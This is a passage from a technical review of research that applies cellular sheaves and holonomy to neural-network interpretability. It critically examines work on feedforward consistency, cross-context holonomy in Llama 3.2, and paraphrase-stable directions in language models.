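and its graph is a path from x through z and a to y. If we fix the inputs at 1 and 1, the disagreement is zero on every edge only when z, a and y are all 2. These are the values that the network computes in its ordinary run, called the *forward pass*.

Bosca and Ghrist prove that this holds for every network of this kind. Each rule determines one new quantity from the previous one, so working forward from the input fixes every quantity exactly once. In matrix form, the coboundary restricted to the unknown quantities is square, with ones on the diagonal and zeros above it. Its determinant is 1, so it has an inverse, and exactly one set of values satisfies all the rules.

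ReLU needs extra care because it isn't linear. The construction replaces it with multiplication by 1 if z is positive and by 0 if z is negative, so the restriction map depends on the data. If we wrongly chose 0 in the example, we would get z = 2, a = 0 and y = 0. These values satisfy the chosen maps, but z is positive, so the multiplier should have been 1. Only the forward pass gives values that satisfy the maps and also have the signs used to choose them.

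A feedforward network's activations therefore always agree with its actual rules, whether its answer is right or wrong, so disagreement between them can't be a sign of hallucination. If a score such as C is above zero on an ordinary run, the disagreement must come from how the score represents the network. The score may use derivatives in place of the real functions, split a sum into separate comparisons, or leave out components.

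The same is true of the earlier conflicts between explanations. Two mechanisms in a model may favor different answers, for example when position points to one name and content to another. But the network adds their contributions, and every neuron has a single value on each input, so a contradiction can arise only between descriptions of the mechanisms, or between a description and the network.

The theorem doesn't directly cover transformers, whose skip connections add a layer's input directly to its output. Bosca and Ghrist point out that a skip connection adds an edge without adding an unknown quantity, so the matrix is no longer square. If the direct path and the layer each contribute 1, the output is 2, but two separate edges would each require it to be 1, as in the example with two inputs. We can avoid this by storing both contributions in one node and adding them on a single edge. The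 general argument then applies to transformers too, even though some of the maps are not linear, because each quantity is computed once from quantities that are already known.

Loops are an exception. In Seely's predictive coding networks, a later layer can send predictions back to an earlier one. Suppose the input requires h₁ = 1, the forward connection requires h₂ = h₁, and the feedback requires h₁ = −h₂. Like the triangle with the flipped sign, these rules have no solution. The smallest total squared disagreement is 2/3, at h₁ = 1/3 and h₂ = 0.

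Seely shows that contradictions of this kind can slow learning. In one experiment, a network was trained to reproduce pairs of numbers, and feedback between neighboring layers initially rotated each pair by an angle θ. At θ = 0 the feedback agreed with the forward connections, and at θ = π (half a turn) it reversed their sign. After 1,000 training steps, only networks that started with θ below 0.4 reached an error of 0.001 or less. All the initial weight matrices were rotations or reflections, so their size can't explain the difference.

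### Fixing more than the input

Disagreement also appears in a feedforward network if we impose a value that it would not compute. Suppose we keep the inputs of the small ReLU network at 1 and 1 but fix the output at 5. Setting z = 3 and a = 4 minimizes the total squared disagreement and leaves an error of 1 on each of the three edges. The forward pass would leave the whole error of 3 on the last edge.

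Bosca and Ghrist call this *pinning* and also apply it to hidden neurons. When researchers test a circuit by overwriting a neuron's activation, only later layers change. Pinning a neuron in the sheaf changes earlier layers as well, so the result is a compromise between the network and the imposed value. The network may never enter that state in an ordinary run, so pinning can't replace an intervention for finding out what a neuron does.

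Their experiments are small, with at most 30 neurons per hidden layer and artificial data with two inputs. They first gave the unknown quantities random values and applied sheaf diffusion, which repeatedly reduces the total disagreement. In every configuration tested, the values converged to those of the forward pass, within the precision of the computer. This confirms the theorem, but diffusion is a slow way to run a network. For a network with 14 hidden neurons, they show 62,500 steps of diffusion, while a forward pass needs a single sweep through the layers.

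Bosca and Ghrist also used the sheaf for training. They fixed the output at the correct answer and let the weights change along with the activations, so that each weight depended only on the values at the two ends of its edge. They compared this with stochastic gradient descent on four tasks, each with one and with two hidden layers. With equal numbers of steps, sheaf training had 8 to 59 times as much error on new data in six of the eight cases. It did better in the other two, which involved sorting points into four classes. In those cases, gradient descent fit the training data more closely but did much worse on new data, which suggests overfitting. They conclude that their framework's value is for now "conceptual and diagnostic, not algorithmic".

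For diagnosis, they took trained networks with one hidden layer, pinned the output to the correct answer, and measured the disagreement on each edge. Total disagreement averaged 0.0035 for a network trained with the sheaf method and 0.0003 for one trained the standard way. In both, most of the disagreement was on the ReLU edge (0.0027 and 0.0002).

Part of this pattern follows from the construction. If a neuron is active, its weighted sum settles halfway between the values implied by the two neighboring edges, so both edges have the same disagreement. If it is inactive, only the ReLU edge can have any disagreement. The ReLU edge therefore always has at least as much disagreement as the weight edge before it, whatever the network has learned. The method also requires the correct answer, so it can show how a known error spreads over the layers but can't detect an unknown one.

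Another diagnostic uses the sheaf Laplacian, the matrix that gives the total squared disagreement. The eigenvector with its smallest eigenvalue is the pattern of errors that diffusion takes longest to remove. In the networks Bosca and Ghrist examined, this pattern was consistently concentrated at the output end, most strongly in shallow networks. They identify the output as a bottleneck for information.

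But a plain chain has the same property. In our small network, where every weight is 1 and nothing has been learned, 54% of the slowest pattern (measured by squared size) is on the output, 35% on a and 11% on z. In a chain with five unknown quantities instead of three, the output's share is 36%. Diffusion is slowest at the end farthest from the fixed input, so the bottleneck may come mostly from the shape of the graph rather than the trained weights. To tell the two apart, we would need to compare trained networks with untrained ones of the same shape.

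## Comparing 128 contexts inside Llama 3.2

The triangle with the flipped sign was an invented case in which one direction in a model's hidden state stood for praise in some contexts and blame in another. *A Gauge Theory of Superposition*, a March 2026 paper by Hossein Javidnia of Dublin City University, looks for conflicts between contexts in a real language model, the version of Meta's Llama 3.2 with three billion parameters. Javidnia divides the model's hidden states into 128 contexts, gives each context its own coordinates, and measures how well the coordinates of neighboring contexts fit together. (Superposition means that a model packs more features into its hidden state than the state has dimensions, so the features interfere with each other.)

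### From hidden states to a graph

Javidnia ran encyclopedia articles, web pages and computer code through the model and recorded the hidden state at layer 16 for every eighth token. This gave about 200,000 hidden states, each a list of 3,072 numbers. A standard clustering algorithm then sorted the states into 128 groups by similarity, and these groups serve as the contexts. Because the algorithm did not use topic labels, a context may not match anything a person would recognize as one.

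Each context has a *frame*, the 32 perpendicular directions along which its hidden states vary most. If the columns of a matrix B_u are the directions for context u, a hidden state x has coordinates B_uᵀx in that frame. These coordinates leave out the part of x perpendicular to all 32 directions.

The clusters don't overlap, so border points take the place of overlaps. A hidden state is a border point of two contexts if their centers are the two closest to it. Linking each context to its six nearest neighbors gives 580 possible connections, but only 192 have the minimum of 256 border points that Javidnia required. The largest connected part of the resulting graph has 90 contexts and 173 connections. The holonomy results cover only this part, so they leave out 38 of the 128 contexts.

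### Overload within a context

The paper describes three obstructions to a global account: overload within a context, mismatch between neighbors, and holonomy around loops. To measure overload, Javidnia trained a separate dictionary of 256 features for each of 40 contexts. If z lists the activations of the features on one hidden state, the number of active features is

(Σ|zᵢ|)² / Σzᵢ².

This is 4 if four features are equally active and the rest are off. The other ingredient is the number of directions that matter for the model's predictions. For each hidden state, Javidnia computed how much a small change in each feature would change the model's error on the next token. Averaging the products of these sensitivities over the context gives a matrix G with *effective rank*

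(tr G)² / tr(G²),

where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. The effective rank is 10 if ten directions matter equally and no others matter at all. The overload index, which Javidnia calls the jamming index, is the average number of active features divided by the effective rank. With 20 active features and an effective rank of 10, it is 2.

Overload should make features interfere. Javidnia measures the interference between two features by the squared cosine of the angle between their directions and gives more weight to pairs whose effects on the prediction are linked. Some interference is unavoidable when there are more features than dimensions. Three directions in a plane, for example, can't all be perpendicular. For n directions in r dimensions, the squared cosines over all ordered pairs of different directions add up to at least n²/r − n, which is 1.5 in this example.

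Javidnia used this inequality to calculate a positive minimum for the interference in 35 of the 40 contexts, and no context fell below its minimum. The inequality is a theorem, so this was guaranteed. A more informative test is whether contexts with a higher overload index have more interference. In Llama they did, with a correlation of 0.63, but the same analysis gave 0.03 for Qwen 2.5 and −0.08 for Gemma 2, two other small language models. Within Llama, the correlation ranged from 0.81 at layer 8 to 0.07 at layer 24. Across 40 contexts, two unrelated quantities can easily have a correlation of ±0.3, so the index did not predict interference in Qwen, in Gemma or at layer 24 of Llama.

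Even the positive correlations may partly result from how interference is measured. Before measuring it, Javidnia projects the features onto a space whose dimension is the effective rank, rounded up. Directions projected onto fewer dimensions overlap more, so a low effective rank tends to raise both the index and the interference, regardless of how many features are active.

### Mismatch between neighbors

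Javidnia builds two translations from the coordinates of a context u to those of its neighbor v. The first, the *transport* Q, depends on the border points. Each border point has coordinates in both frames, so a linear regression can find the matrix that best predicts the coordinates in v from those in u. Q is the rotation closest to this matrix (reflections count as rotations here). The second translation, a matching rule P, depends only on the frames. It is the rotation closest to B_vᵀB_u, the table of cosines between the directions of the two frames.

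The *mismatch*, which Javidnia calls proxy shearing, is

‖Q − P‖ / (2√k),

where k = 32 is the number of directions in a frame and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. It is 0 if the translations are identical and 1 if they are exact opposites. Two unrelated rotations score about 0.71. The median in Llama was 0.21, which is the score of two translations that differ by about 24 degrees in every direction.

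P and Q can differ only because the frames discard information. If the border points lay entirely within u's frame, the regression would recover B_vᵀB_u, apart from a slight effect of regularization, and the mismatch would be nearly zero. Otherwise, the regression also reflects any correlation between the part of the hidden state that u's frame keeps and the part it discards.

Suppose hidden states are points (a, b) in a plane and each frame keeps one direction. Frame u records a, and frame v records (a + b)/√2. These directions are 45 degrees apart, so their cosine is positive and P = 1. If all the border points lie on the line b = −3a, then v's coordinate is −2a/√2, or about −1.4a, so Q = −1. The mismatch is 1, the highest possible score, even though both frames describe the same points correctly. Statisticians call this effect omitted-variable bias.

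If every frame included all 3,072 directions, nothing would be left out and the mismatch would disappear. Frames of 32 directions are far from complete. Going from 16 to 32 directions lowered the median mismatch when Javidnia used 64 contexts but made little difference with 128 or 256.

### Holonomy around loops

As in the triangle with the flipped sign, translations that work for every pair can still fail around a loop. *What a collective can hold in common* (Salahshour, 2026) gives the example of three people who each turn a direction by 180 degrees before passing it on, so that it comes back reversed. The net change around a loop is called the *holonomy*.

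Javidnia first computes a defect g = PᵀQ for each connection, which translates with the transport and then undoes the translation with the matching rule. If P and Q agree, g is the identity I. The product of the defects around a loop is its holonomy h, with the score

‖h − I‖ / √(2k).

This score is 0 if the loop changes nothing and about 1 for a random rotation. A loop that reverses every direction scores √2, which is above the maximum of 1 given in the paper.

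A graph with 173 connections has an enormous number of loops, but checking 84 of them is enough. A *spanning tree* of 89 connections links all 90 contexts without forming a loop, and each of the remaining 84 connections closes one loop with the tree. Starting from one context and moving outward along the tree, we can redefine the coordinates of each new context so that the defect on the connection to it becomes the identity. The defect on each closing connection is then the holonomy of its loop, because every other defect on that loop is the identity.

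For example, suppose the defects around a triangle are rotations by 10, 20 and 30 degrees. If we turn the coordinates of the second context back by 10 degrees and those of the third back by 30, the first two defects vanish. The last becomes 60 degrees, the total around the loop.

The mean score in Llama was 0.554 and the highest was 0.842. A loop that turned every direction by about 46 degrees would have the mean score. Javidnia also confirmed that the defects on the tree were zero to within about 0.00002, and that those on the closing connections matched a direct calculation of the holonomy. Salahshour proves the same result for any network of reversible translations that preserve lengths. The check would therefore succeed for any set of rotations, so it tests the code rather than the model.

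There is also a problem with multiplying the defects around a loop. As the paper defines it, the defect g begins and ends in u's coordinates, because P undoes the translation into v's. The next defect on the loop begins in v's coordinates. Multiplying the two treats the first direction of u's frame as the first direction of v's, and so on, although these directions may be unrelated.

The score can then depend on arbitrary choices, such as which end of an axis counts as positive. Suppose each frame has two directions, and the defects around a triangle are 45 degrees clockwise, 45 degrees counterclockwise and zero. They cancel, so the score is 0. If we flip one axis of the second context, its counterclockwise defect becomes clockwise. The defects then add up to a quarter-turn and the score is 1, although the hidden states haven't changed. An average over 84 loops may be less sensitive to such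 choices than the score of a single loop. Multiplying the transports themselves would avoid the problem, because each transport ends in the coordinates where the next one begins.

The scores also depend on the matching rule. If we used the transport as the matching rule, every defect would be the identity and there would be no holonomy. So Javidnia describes the results as conditional on the chosen matching rule, and says they don't prove anything about the topology of the underlying space.

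The loops may not add much to what the mismatches already show. If every connection had a defect of 24 degrees, the typical size in Llama, and the defects turned in unrelated directions, a loop of four connections would score about 0.55 on average, almost exactly the observed mean. One would have to compare each loop with the mismatches on its own connections to find out whether holonomy is a separate obstruction.

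A single score also doesn't show how much the contexts could still share. The score would be 0.56 if a loop left 22 of the 32 directions unchanged and turned the other ten by 90 degrees. It would be about the same if the loop turned all 32 by 46 degrees, but then no direction would stay unchanged. As Salahshour explains, the data that everyone can share are exactly those that every loop leaves unchanged. In the language of cellular sheaves, these are the global sections. Two loops that each preserve only one direction leave nothing to share if those directions differ. The dimension of the shared space would therefore be more informative about a possible global account than the average score is.

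### Other layers and models

Javidnia repeated the analysis at five other layers of Llama and at layer 16 of Qwen and Gemma.

| Model and layer | Loops | Mean holonomy | Median mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, layer 4 | 24 | 0.668 | 0.262 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, layer 8 | 76 | 0.578 | 0.214 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, layer 12 | 101 | 0.430 | 0.162 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, layer 16 | 84 | 0.554 | 0.206 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, layer 20 | 85 | 0.607 | 0.208 |
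| Llama 3.2 3B, layer 24 | 80 | 0.588 | 0.225 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B, layer 16 | 61 | 0.690 | 0.239 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 16 | 80 | 0.546 | 0.173 |

In Llama, both measures are highest at layer 4, lowest at layer 12, and higher again in later layers. We would expect them to move together if holonomy is mostly accumulated mismatch. The result for layer 4 comes from a connected part with only 40 contexts, so it may not be representative.

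Qwen has the highest holonomy in the table, but this may not reflect a difference between the models. They have different numbers of layers, so layer 16 is not at the same relative depth in each. The variation within Llama, from 0.430 to 0.668, is larger than the gap between Llama and Qwen at layer 16.

### How much holonomy would chance produce?

As a null control, Javidnia replaced each frame with 32 random perpendicular directions and kept everything else the same. The mean holonomy rose from 0.554 to 1.002, and the median mismatch rose from 0.21 to 0.64. Javidnia concludes that the original scores reflect geometry the model has learned rather than an arbitrary choice of frames.

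This control is weak because a random rotation scores about 1 by construction. A random frame also keeps, on average, only 32/3,072 (about 1%) of a hidden state's squared length. The control shows that frames fitted to the data fit together better than frames that discard about 99% of the squared length. It doesn't show how much of the 0.554 comes from errors in estimating the frames and transports.

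Some other results in the paper suggest that estimation error matters. For one connection, the average mismatch was 0.074 when Javidnia estimated it from 256 border points, but 0.040 with 2,736. The main analysis accepts connections with as few as 256 points. Removing the connections with the least reliable transports also lowered the mean holonomy to 0.456, although only 17 loops remained. The paper lists 0.374 as the largest mismatch in the main analysis, but its example of a connection from that analysis has a mismatch of about 0.70, close to the value for unrelated rotations.

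The mean holonomy was stable when Javidnia varied the procedure. It stayed between 0.545 and 0.558 over five random seeds, between 0.537 and 0.576 when the number of contexts ranged from 64 to 256 and the frames had 16 or 32 directions, and between 0.551 and 0.582 when each context had four to eight neighbors. These reruns make it unlikely that the result depends on one particular setting, but they don't rule out a bias in the method, which would affect every rerun.

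A better null control would split one homogeneous context into several artificial ones. We could assign its hidden states to the parts at random, fit a frame to each part, and estimate the transports from held-out points. The parts would have the same underlying distribution, so any holonomy would come from estimation error. Random parts have no borders, however, so this control would miss the effect of clustering. To include it, we could generate artificial hidden states from a single bell-shaped distribution and run the whole procedure on them. If the mean holonomy were again about 0.55, the result for Llama would not be evidence of separate contexts.

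Both Javidnia and Salahshour prove that the error in a loop's holonomy is at most the sum of the errors on its connections. A score of 0.554 on a loop of four connections could therefore occur with no true holonomy if each connection has an error of 0.14 on the same scale.

Sevetlidis and Pavlidis (2026), in *Gauge-invariant representation holonomy*, show how much the estimation method can matter. They study image-recognition networks and use loops of inputs instead of loops of contexts. For a given image, they choose 12 points on a small circle around it in the space of possible images. They fit a rotation from the network's representations near each point to those near the next, then multiply the rotations around the circle. They fit each rotation using other images with similar representations. On a scale from 0 to 1, the score was about 0.0000006 when they used one shared set of these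 images for both ends of a step, and 0.222 when they chose a separate set for each end.

They also included null controls, which Javidnia's study lacks. A linear network and a loop of almost zero size should both have no holonomy, and both scored below a millionth. Their main results are barely distinguishable from these controls. With a shared set, their published algorithm aligns a set of points with itself, so the best rotation is no rotation. The exact score should then be zero for any network. Most of the reported scores are a few millionths or less and look like rounding error. In one table, the linear network scored 0.00000033, while two layers of a trained network scored 0.00000045 and 0.00000060.

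### Coordinates are not explanations

A model may not use holonomy even when the holonomy is real. In *Do Sheaf Neural Networks Use Holonomy?*, Grover and Bourgerie (2026) tested this in small networks that learn a rotation for every edge of a graph. They trained the networks to count the triangles in a graph and measured how far the rotations around each triangle were from canceling. The average was about 1 degree with 30 training graphs and about 45 degrees with 3,000.

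They then altered the rotations in the trained networks without retraining them. In networks trained on 1,000 graphs, flattening the rotations (replacing them with similar ones that cancel around every loop) raised the mean squared error by 1.5. This is a large increase, since always guessing the average count gives an error of about 1. But shuffling the rotations among the edges raised the error by 1.7, and removing them raised it by 2.0. The networks evidently depended on their particular rotations, but the twist did not predict how well they counted or how much flattening harmed them. Networks trained without any rotations could do better than those trained with them.

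Javidnia did not intervene on Llama in this way. The link to the model's behavior would also be less direct there, because the transports are not part of Llama. A researcher fits them afterward to describe its hidden states.

The comparison between contexts also uses no human-written explanations. A frame consists of the directions of greatest variation, which nobody has interpreted, and the dictionary features appear only in the overload analysis. Differences between frames need not cause problems for explanations, because all the frames lie in the same 3,072-dimensional space. For example, one direction could track sentiment in both news and dialogue, even if the two contexts differ in what else varies. Their frames could then be very different, but a single sentiment probe would still work in both.

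Conversely, explanations can conflict even when the frames match. If all three contexts in the flipped triangle had the same frame and their hidden states varied in the same way, every transport would be the identity, and both the mismatch and the holonomy would be zero. To detect the conflict, researchers would have to test what the direction means in each context, for example by checking whether a probe fitted to dialogue is accurate on news.

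## Testing whether representations agree across paraphrases

Agreement is easier to test when we know in advance what should stay the same. "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" and "Paris is home to the Eiffel Tower" express one fact, so a probe that reads out the fact should give the same result for both. Grant and Wang (October 2026) use such pairs to find directions in a model's hidden state that agree across paraphrases. Their opening claim that earlier interpretability research does not test for this kind of consistency is a little too strong, because *PSF-Med* (2026) had already used dictionary features to explain why medical models are sensitive to rewording.

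### Stable and variable directions

In this sheaf, each sentence is a node. Its data are the model's hidden state h at a layer about two-thirds of the way through, averaged over the sentence's tokens. An edge connects the two sentences of a paraphrase pair. Every node has the same restriction map, a matrix Pᵀ that reduces the hidden state to 128 numbers. In the main version, P keeps the 128 directions along which the hidden states vary most. The disagreement on an edge is then

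Δ = Pᵀ(h₁ − h₂),

where h₁ and h₂ are the hidden states of the two paraphrases. Grant and Wang combine these disagreements into one matrix,

L = the average of ΔΔᵀ over all pairs.

For any direction w of length 1, wᵀLw is the average squared disagreement between paraphrases along w. Paraphrases therefore agree most along the eigenvectors of L with the smallest eigenvalues, which we can call the *stable* directions, and differ most along those with the largest eigenvalues, the *variable* directions. The experiments use 20 of each.

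Suppose hidden states have only two coordinates, x and y, and P leaves them unchanged.

| Sentence | (x, y) | x − y | x + y |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Eiffel Tower is in Paris | (4, 0) | 4 | 4 |
| Paris is home to the Eiffel Tower | (5, 2) | 3 | 7 |
| The Colosseum is in Rome | (0, 4) | −4 | 4 |
| Rome is home to the Colosseum | (2, 5) | −3 | 7 |

The paraphrases differ by (1, 2) in the first pair and (2, 1) in the second (the sign doesn't matter), so L has rows (2.5, 2) and (2, 2.5). Its eigenvalues are 0.5 for the direction of x − y and 4.5 for the direction of x + y. The stable score x − y depends mostly on the fact, while the variable score x + y depends only on the wording.

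A stable direction can still be uninformative. A coordinate that never changed, like the probe that always outputs zero, would be perfectly stable but would have the same value for Paris and Rome.

Grant and Wang label the two sets of directions H⁰ and H¹, but these are not the cohomology spaces of the same names. Grant and Wang call their use of the term a mnemonic. A graph of separate pairs has no loops, so its true H¹ is zero. The true H⁰ contains every assignment of hidden states to sentences in which paraphrases agree after projection, including assignments the model would never produce.

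The example also works without sheaves, because a single shared P compares all sentences by plain equality. Grant and Wang prove that L = PᵀCP, where C is the average of (h₁ − h₂)(h₁ − h₂)ᵀ, essentially the covariance matrix of the paraphrase differences. *Applied Sheaf Theory For Multi-agent Artificial Intelligence (Reinforcement Learning) Systems* (2025) points out that with one number per node and equality on every edge, the sheaf Laplacian is just the ordinary graph Laplacian.

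Engineers have long used such matrices. *Simple Language Normalization Wins* (2026) describes a system that recognizes speakers across languages. It computes the differences between recordings of one person in two languages and removes the directions in which these differences vary most. *A Survey on Metric Learning for Feature Vectors and Structured Data* (2013) covers Relevant Component Analysis, a related method from 2002 that gives less weight to whatever varies within groups of examples that belong together.

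### Retrieving facts

Grant and Wang used CounterFact, a dataset of facts with several phrasings each, to test whether the stable directions are informative. They fitted the directions on 350 facts and tested them on 150 others. They represented each fact by the average of its phrasings and checked whether each test sentence was nearest to the right fact. The candidates all shared the same relation, so a sentence about the capital of France was compared only with facts about capitals.

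The table gives the percentage of correct answers. It also includes two standard methods, linear discriminant analysis (LDA) and neighborhood components analysis (NCA), which use labels that identify the fact in each training sentence. Both also produce 20 dimensions.

| Model | Full hidden state | 20 stable directions | LDA | NCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 43.1 | 84.9 | 87.4 | 88.3 |
| Phi-2 | 69.1 | 87.6 | 84.9 | 83.3 |
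| Mistral-7B | 77.4 | 86.9 | 90.1 | 88.3 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 81.3 | 82.6 | 88.5 | 86.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 50.3 | 64.8 | 72.5 | 72.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 54.4 | 77.4 | 76.1 | 76.3 |
| Llama-2-7B | 68.2 | 80.6 | 83.5 | 84.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 72.7 | 87.8 | 86.5 | 86.0 |

The stable directions outperform the full hidden state on every model but do worse than both supervised methods on five of the eight models. On average they are about two points behind, which is a good result for a method that needs only paraphrase pairs. The pairs still require a form of labeling, because someone has to know that two sentences express the same fact.

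Grant and Wang's main comparison is with LEACE. As Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues explain in *LEACE* (2023), the method hides one concept from all linear classifiers while changing the representation as little as possible. Grant and Wang used it to erase the distinction between paraphrases and non-paraphrases, which removes only one direction out of hundreds or thousands. The stable directions scored 17.1 points higher on average than the part of the hidden state that LEACE keeps. That part was exactly as accurate as the full hidden state on all eight models, so the 17.1 points are just the gain over using the full hidden state unchanged.

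Harder baselines would help explain the gain. The 20 directions of greatest overall variation averaged only 30.5%, well below the 51.2% for 20 random directions. This suggests that the most variable directions interfere with measuring which hidden states are close. According to *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025), some models, including GPT-2, have a few dimensions with very large values, and in such models one or two directions can account for 50 to 90% of the variance in the middle layers. GPT-2 also has the lowest accuracy with its full hidden state and the largest gain from the stable directions. The stable directions may therefore work mainly because they vary little overall, regardless of how much they vary between paraphrases. We could test this by keeping the 20 of the 128 directions that vary least overall, chosen without using paraphrases, but none of the baselines does this.

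The choice of restriction map made little difference, although it should be the informative part of a cellular sheaf. The average was 81.6% with the fitted P, 74.2% with a random P, and 77.5% with no projection.

The stable directions' advantage over the full hidden state also depends on the test. In an easier test with 60 candidate facts of various relations, the full state did better on four of six models, including Mistral (100% against 80.7%). In an earlier workshop version of the paper, Grant and Wang tested Mistral with same-relation candidates and found 98.5% for the full state and 81.7% for the stable directions. The October figures for Mistral reverse that order, with 77.7% for the full state and 87.1% for the stable directions. The full state needs no fitting, so its drop of 21 points must come from the choice of facts or some other detail of the test.

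The directions also transfer poorly. When Grant and Wang fitted P on news sentences, questions or sentences with swapped words, average accuracy on CounterFact fell to between 56 and 60%, below the full hidden state's average of about 64.5%. The stable directions are thus themselves a local explanation, because they work best on the kind of text used to find them.

### Comparing all paraphrases of a fact

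Grant and Wang connected all five phrasings of each fact in a ring, rather than comparing them only in separate pairs, and recalculated the stable directions. Average accuracy rose from 80.8% to 87.3%, and all eight models improved. Connecting every phrasing to every other brought no further improvement on average.

One experiment compared a ring of five phrasings with an open path through six, which also has five edges, to test whether closing the loop helps. The path beat the separate pairs by 7.7 points. The ring was 0.5 points better than the path on average, but the difference was not significant on any model. This makes sense because the edge that closes a ring is redundant, like the third rule in the plain triangle.

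Grant and Wang conclude that the gain comes from constraining all the phrasings jointly. However, the ring and the path also have more comparisons per fact than the pairs do, which might give a better estimate of the covariance. Using as many separate pairs as the ring or path has comparisons, drawn from more facts, would distinguish the two explanations. Grant and Wang also describe the pairs unclearly. In places, they say that the pairs form a chain through a fact's phrasings, but such a chain would already be a joint constraint.

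When all phrasings of a fact are connected, they form a separate piece of the graph. The graph then contains the same information as the labels that LDA and NCA use, so the 87.3% result no longer shows that a method with less supervision outperformed them.

### Removing the variable directions

A direction that is useful for retrieving facts may still play no part in the model's own computation, so Grant and Wang tested how much the output changes when they remove part of the hidden state. In the main experiment, they used individual coordinates of the hidden state as a proxy for the variable directions. They ranked the coordinates by how much they differ between paraphrases and set the top 20 or 64 to zero. Across nine models, this had 5.6 to 26.5 times as much effect on the output as zeroing control coordinates. For five of the models, the figure comes from whichever of three layers gave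 the highest ratio.

The controls were supposed to be about as variable as the top set, but no other coordinates can match it, because the top set is defined as the most variable ones. Grant and Wang acknowledge that the controls together had only 13 to 53% of the top set's variability. If a coordinate's effect were proportional to its variability, this mismatch alone would produce ratios between about 1.9 and 7.7. It probably doesn't explain a ratio of 26.5, but it could explain much of the smaller ones.

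Zeroing a coordinate also removes its average value, which may be large. *BERT Busters* (2021) found that disabling a few outlier dimensions severely damaged the outputs of older language models, while disabling the same number of other dimensions had almost no effect. If the coordinates that vary most between paraphrases include such outliers, zeroing them could damage the outputs for reasons that have little to do with paraphrasing. Replacing each coordinate with its mean would be a better test.

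The two accounts of the experiment also conflict. The workshop version by Grant and Wang reports the same ratios and confidence intervals for four models as the October paper, but it describes a different test. It matches controls on total variance and uses another measure of the change in output. At least one description is presumably wrong. For Mistral, the ratio is 3.45 in the workshop version and 19.7 in the October paper.

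In another experiment, Grant and Wang removed the 20 variable directions themselves. This changed the model's next-word predictions 18 to 398 times as much as removing 20 random directions. That comparison is weak, since 20 random directions out of 4,096 contain on average about 0.5% of a hidden state's squared length. They also tried removing random directions that were meant to have matching variance, and measured how often the model could still complete a fact. Recall on Mistral fell from 46.7% to 0% without the variable directions but was 47.0% without the random ones. On Llama-2-7B, it fell from 47.3% to 4.7% without the variable directions but was 48.7% without the random ones. However, the variances did not match, since the hidden states still varied 5.6 to 6.6 times as much along the variable directions as along the random ones.

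These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that the stable directions hold the content and the variable ones hold the wording. Models can't recall facts without the variable directions, but removing the stable directions did less damage than removing random ones on eight of the nine models. The directions in this experiment came from news paraphrases rather than CounterFact, so they may differ from those that retrieve facts so well. Still, we have no evidence that a model uses the stable directions when it states a fact, so they may be good probes but not a faithful explanation.

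### Loops through the layers

Grant and Wang create a graph with loops by placing copies of the sentences at several layers of the model. Horizontal edges connect paraphrases at the same layer, and vertical edges connect a sentence to itself at the next layer, so each pair forms a square between neighboring layers. With N pairs and L layers, the graph has N(L − 1) independent loops, or 30 for 30 pairs and two layers.

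They ask whether moving to a paraphrase and moving to the next layer give the same result in either order. Let a and b be the coordinates of two paraphrases at one layer, measured from the average sentence, and a′ and b′ their coordinates at the next. Let R be the rotation that best maps the coordinates of all the sentences at the first layer to those at the next. The horizontal edges have the values b − a and b′ − a′, and the vertical edges have the values a′ − Ra and b′ − Rb, which are the errors of the rotation. The sum around the square is

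(b − a) + (b′ − Rb) − (b′ − a′) − (a′ − Ra) = (b − a) − R(b − a).

If a sum is not zero, no values at the nodes can fully explain the edge values, as with the circular judge. The *harmonic mass* is the share of the edge values' total squared size that remains unexplained. Random values on a two-layer grid would have an average harmonic mass of 0.25. The six models tested had harmonic masses between 0.0001 and 0.079.

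The next layer's coordinates a′ and b′ cancel out of the loop sum, so the sum depends only on the paraphrase difference b − a at the first layer and on how far R is from leaving that difference unchanged. For example, if a layer rotates every hidden state by exactly 90 degrees, the order of the two moves makes no difference, because b′ − a′ = R(b − a), but the loop sum is not zero. If R is the identity, the sum is zero even if the layer treats the two paraphrases very differently. We could test the order directly by comparing b′ − a′ with R(b − a).

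R also depends on arbitrary choices, because the coordinates at each layer are principal components, whose signs have no meaning. For example, if a pair has the single coordinates −1 and 1 at both layers, R is 1 and the harmonic mass is 0. Reversing the axis at the next layer changes the coordinates there to 1 and −1, so R becomes −1 and the harmonic mass rises to 0.5, even though the hidden states have not changed. A fixed rule for choosing signs would make the results reproducible but would still be arbitrary. Grant and Wang note that only the difference between R and the identity contributes to the mass and that the mass depends on the chosen coordinates, but they still interpret the mass as a failure of the two moves to commute.

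### Harmonic mass and steering

The harmonic mass could still be a useful predictor, whatever it measures. Grant and Wang compared it with a model's fragility under *steering* (changing a model's behavior by adding a vector to its hidden states). They added random vectors 30% as long as a typical hidden state and recorded how often the model's text still contained the right entity for a CounterFact prompt.

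| Model | Harmonic mass, 2 layers | 8 layers | 16 layers | Facts preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.0001 | 0.0004 | 0.0008 | 39.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.004 | 36.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.0001 | 0.016 | 0.096 | 34.3% |
| Phi-2 | 0.033 | 0.109 | 0.067 | 27.5% |
| GPT-2 | 0.036 | 0.083 | – | 9.1% |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.079 | 0.047 | 0.028 | 4.2% |

With two layers, the three models with the lowest harmonic mass are also the three most robust. The rank correlation between harmonic mass and fragility is 0.90, with a one-sided p-value of 0.014. The split between robust and fragile models also holds with four and eight layers, and with 64 or 128 coordinates instead of 8.

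The pattern does not hold with sixteen layers. Qwen, one of the robust models, then has the highest harmonic mass of all, and Llama-2-7B, the most fragile, has less than Phi-2. The rank correlation is 0.77 with four or eight layers and 0.60 with sixteen, which excludes GPT-2 because it has only twelve. Neither value is significant at the 5% level. Without a reason to prefer two layers, we should be careful about that result, the strongest of the four. With only six models, a measure unrelated to fragility would also put the right three at the bottom one time in 20.

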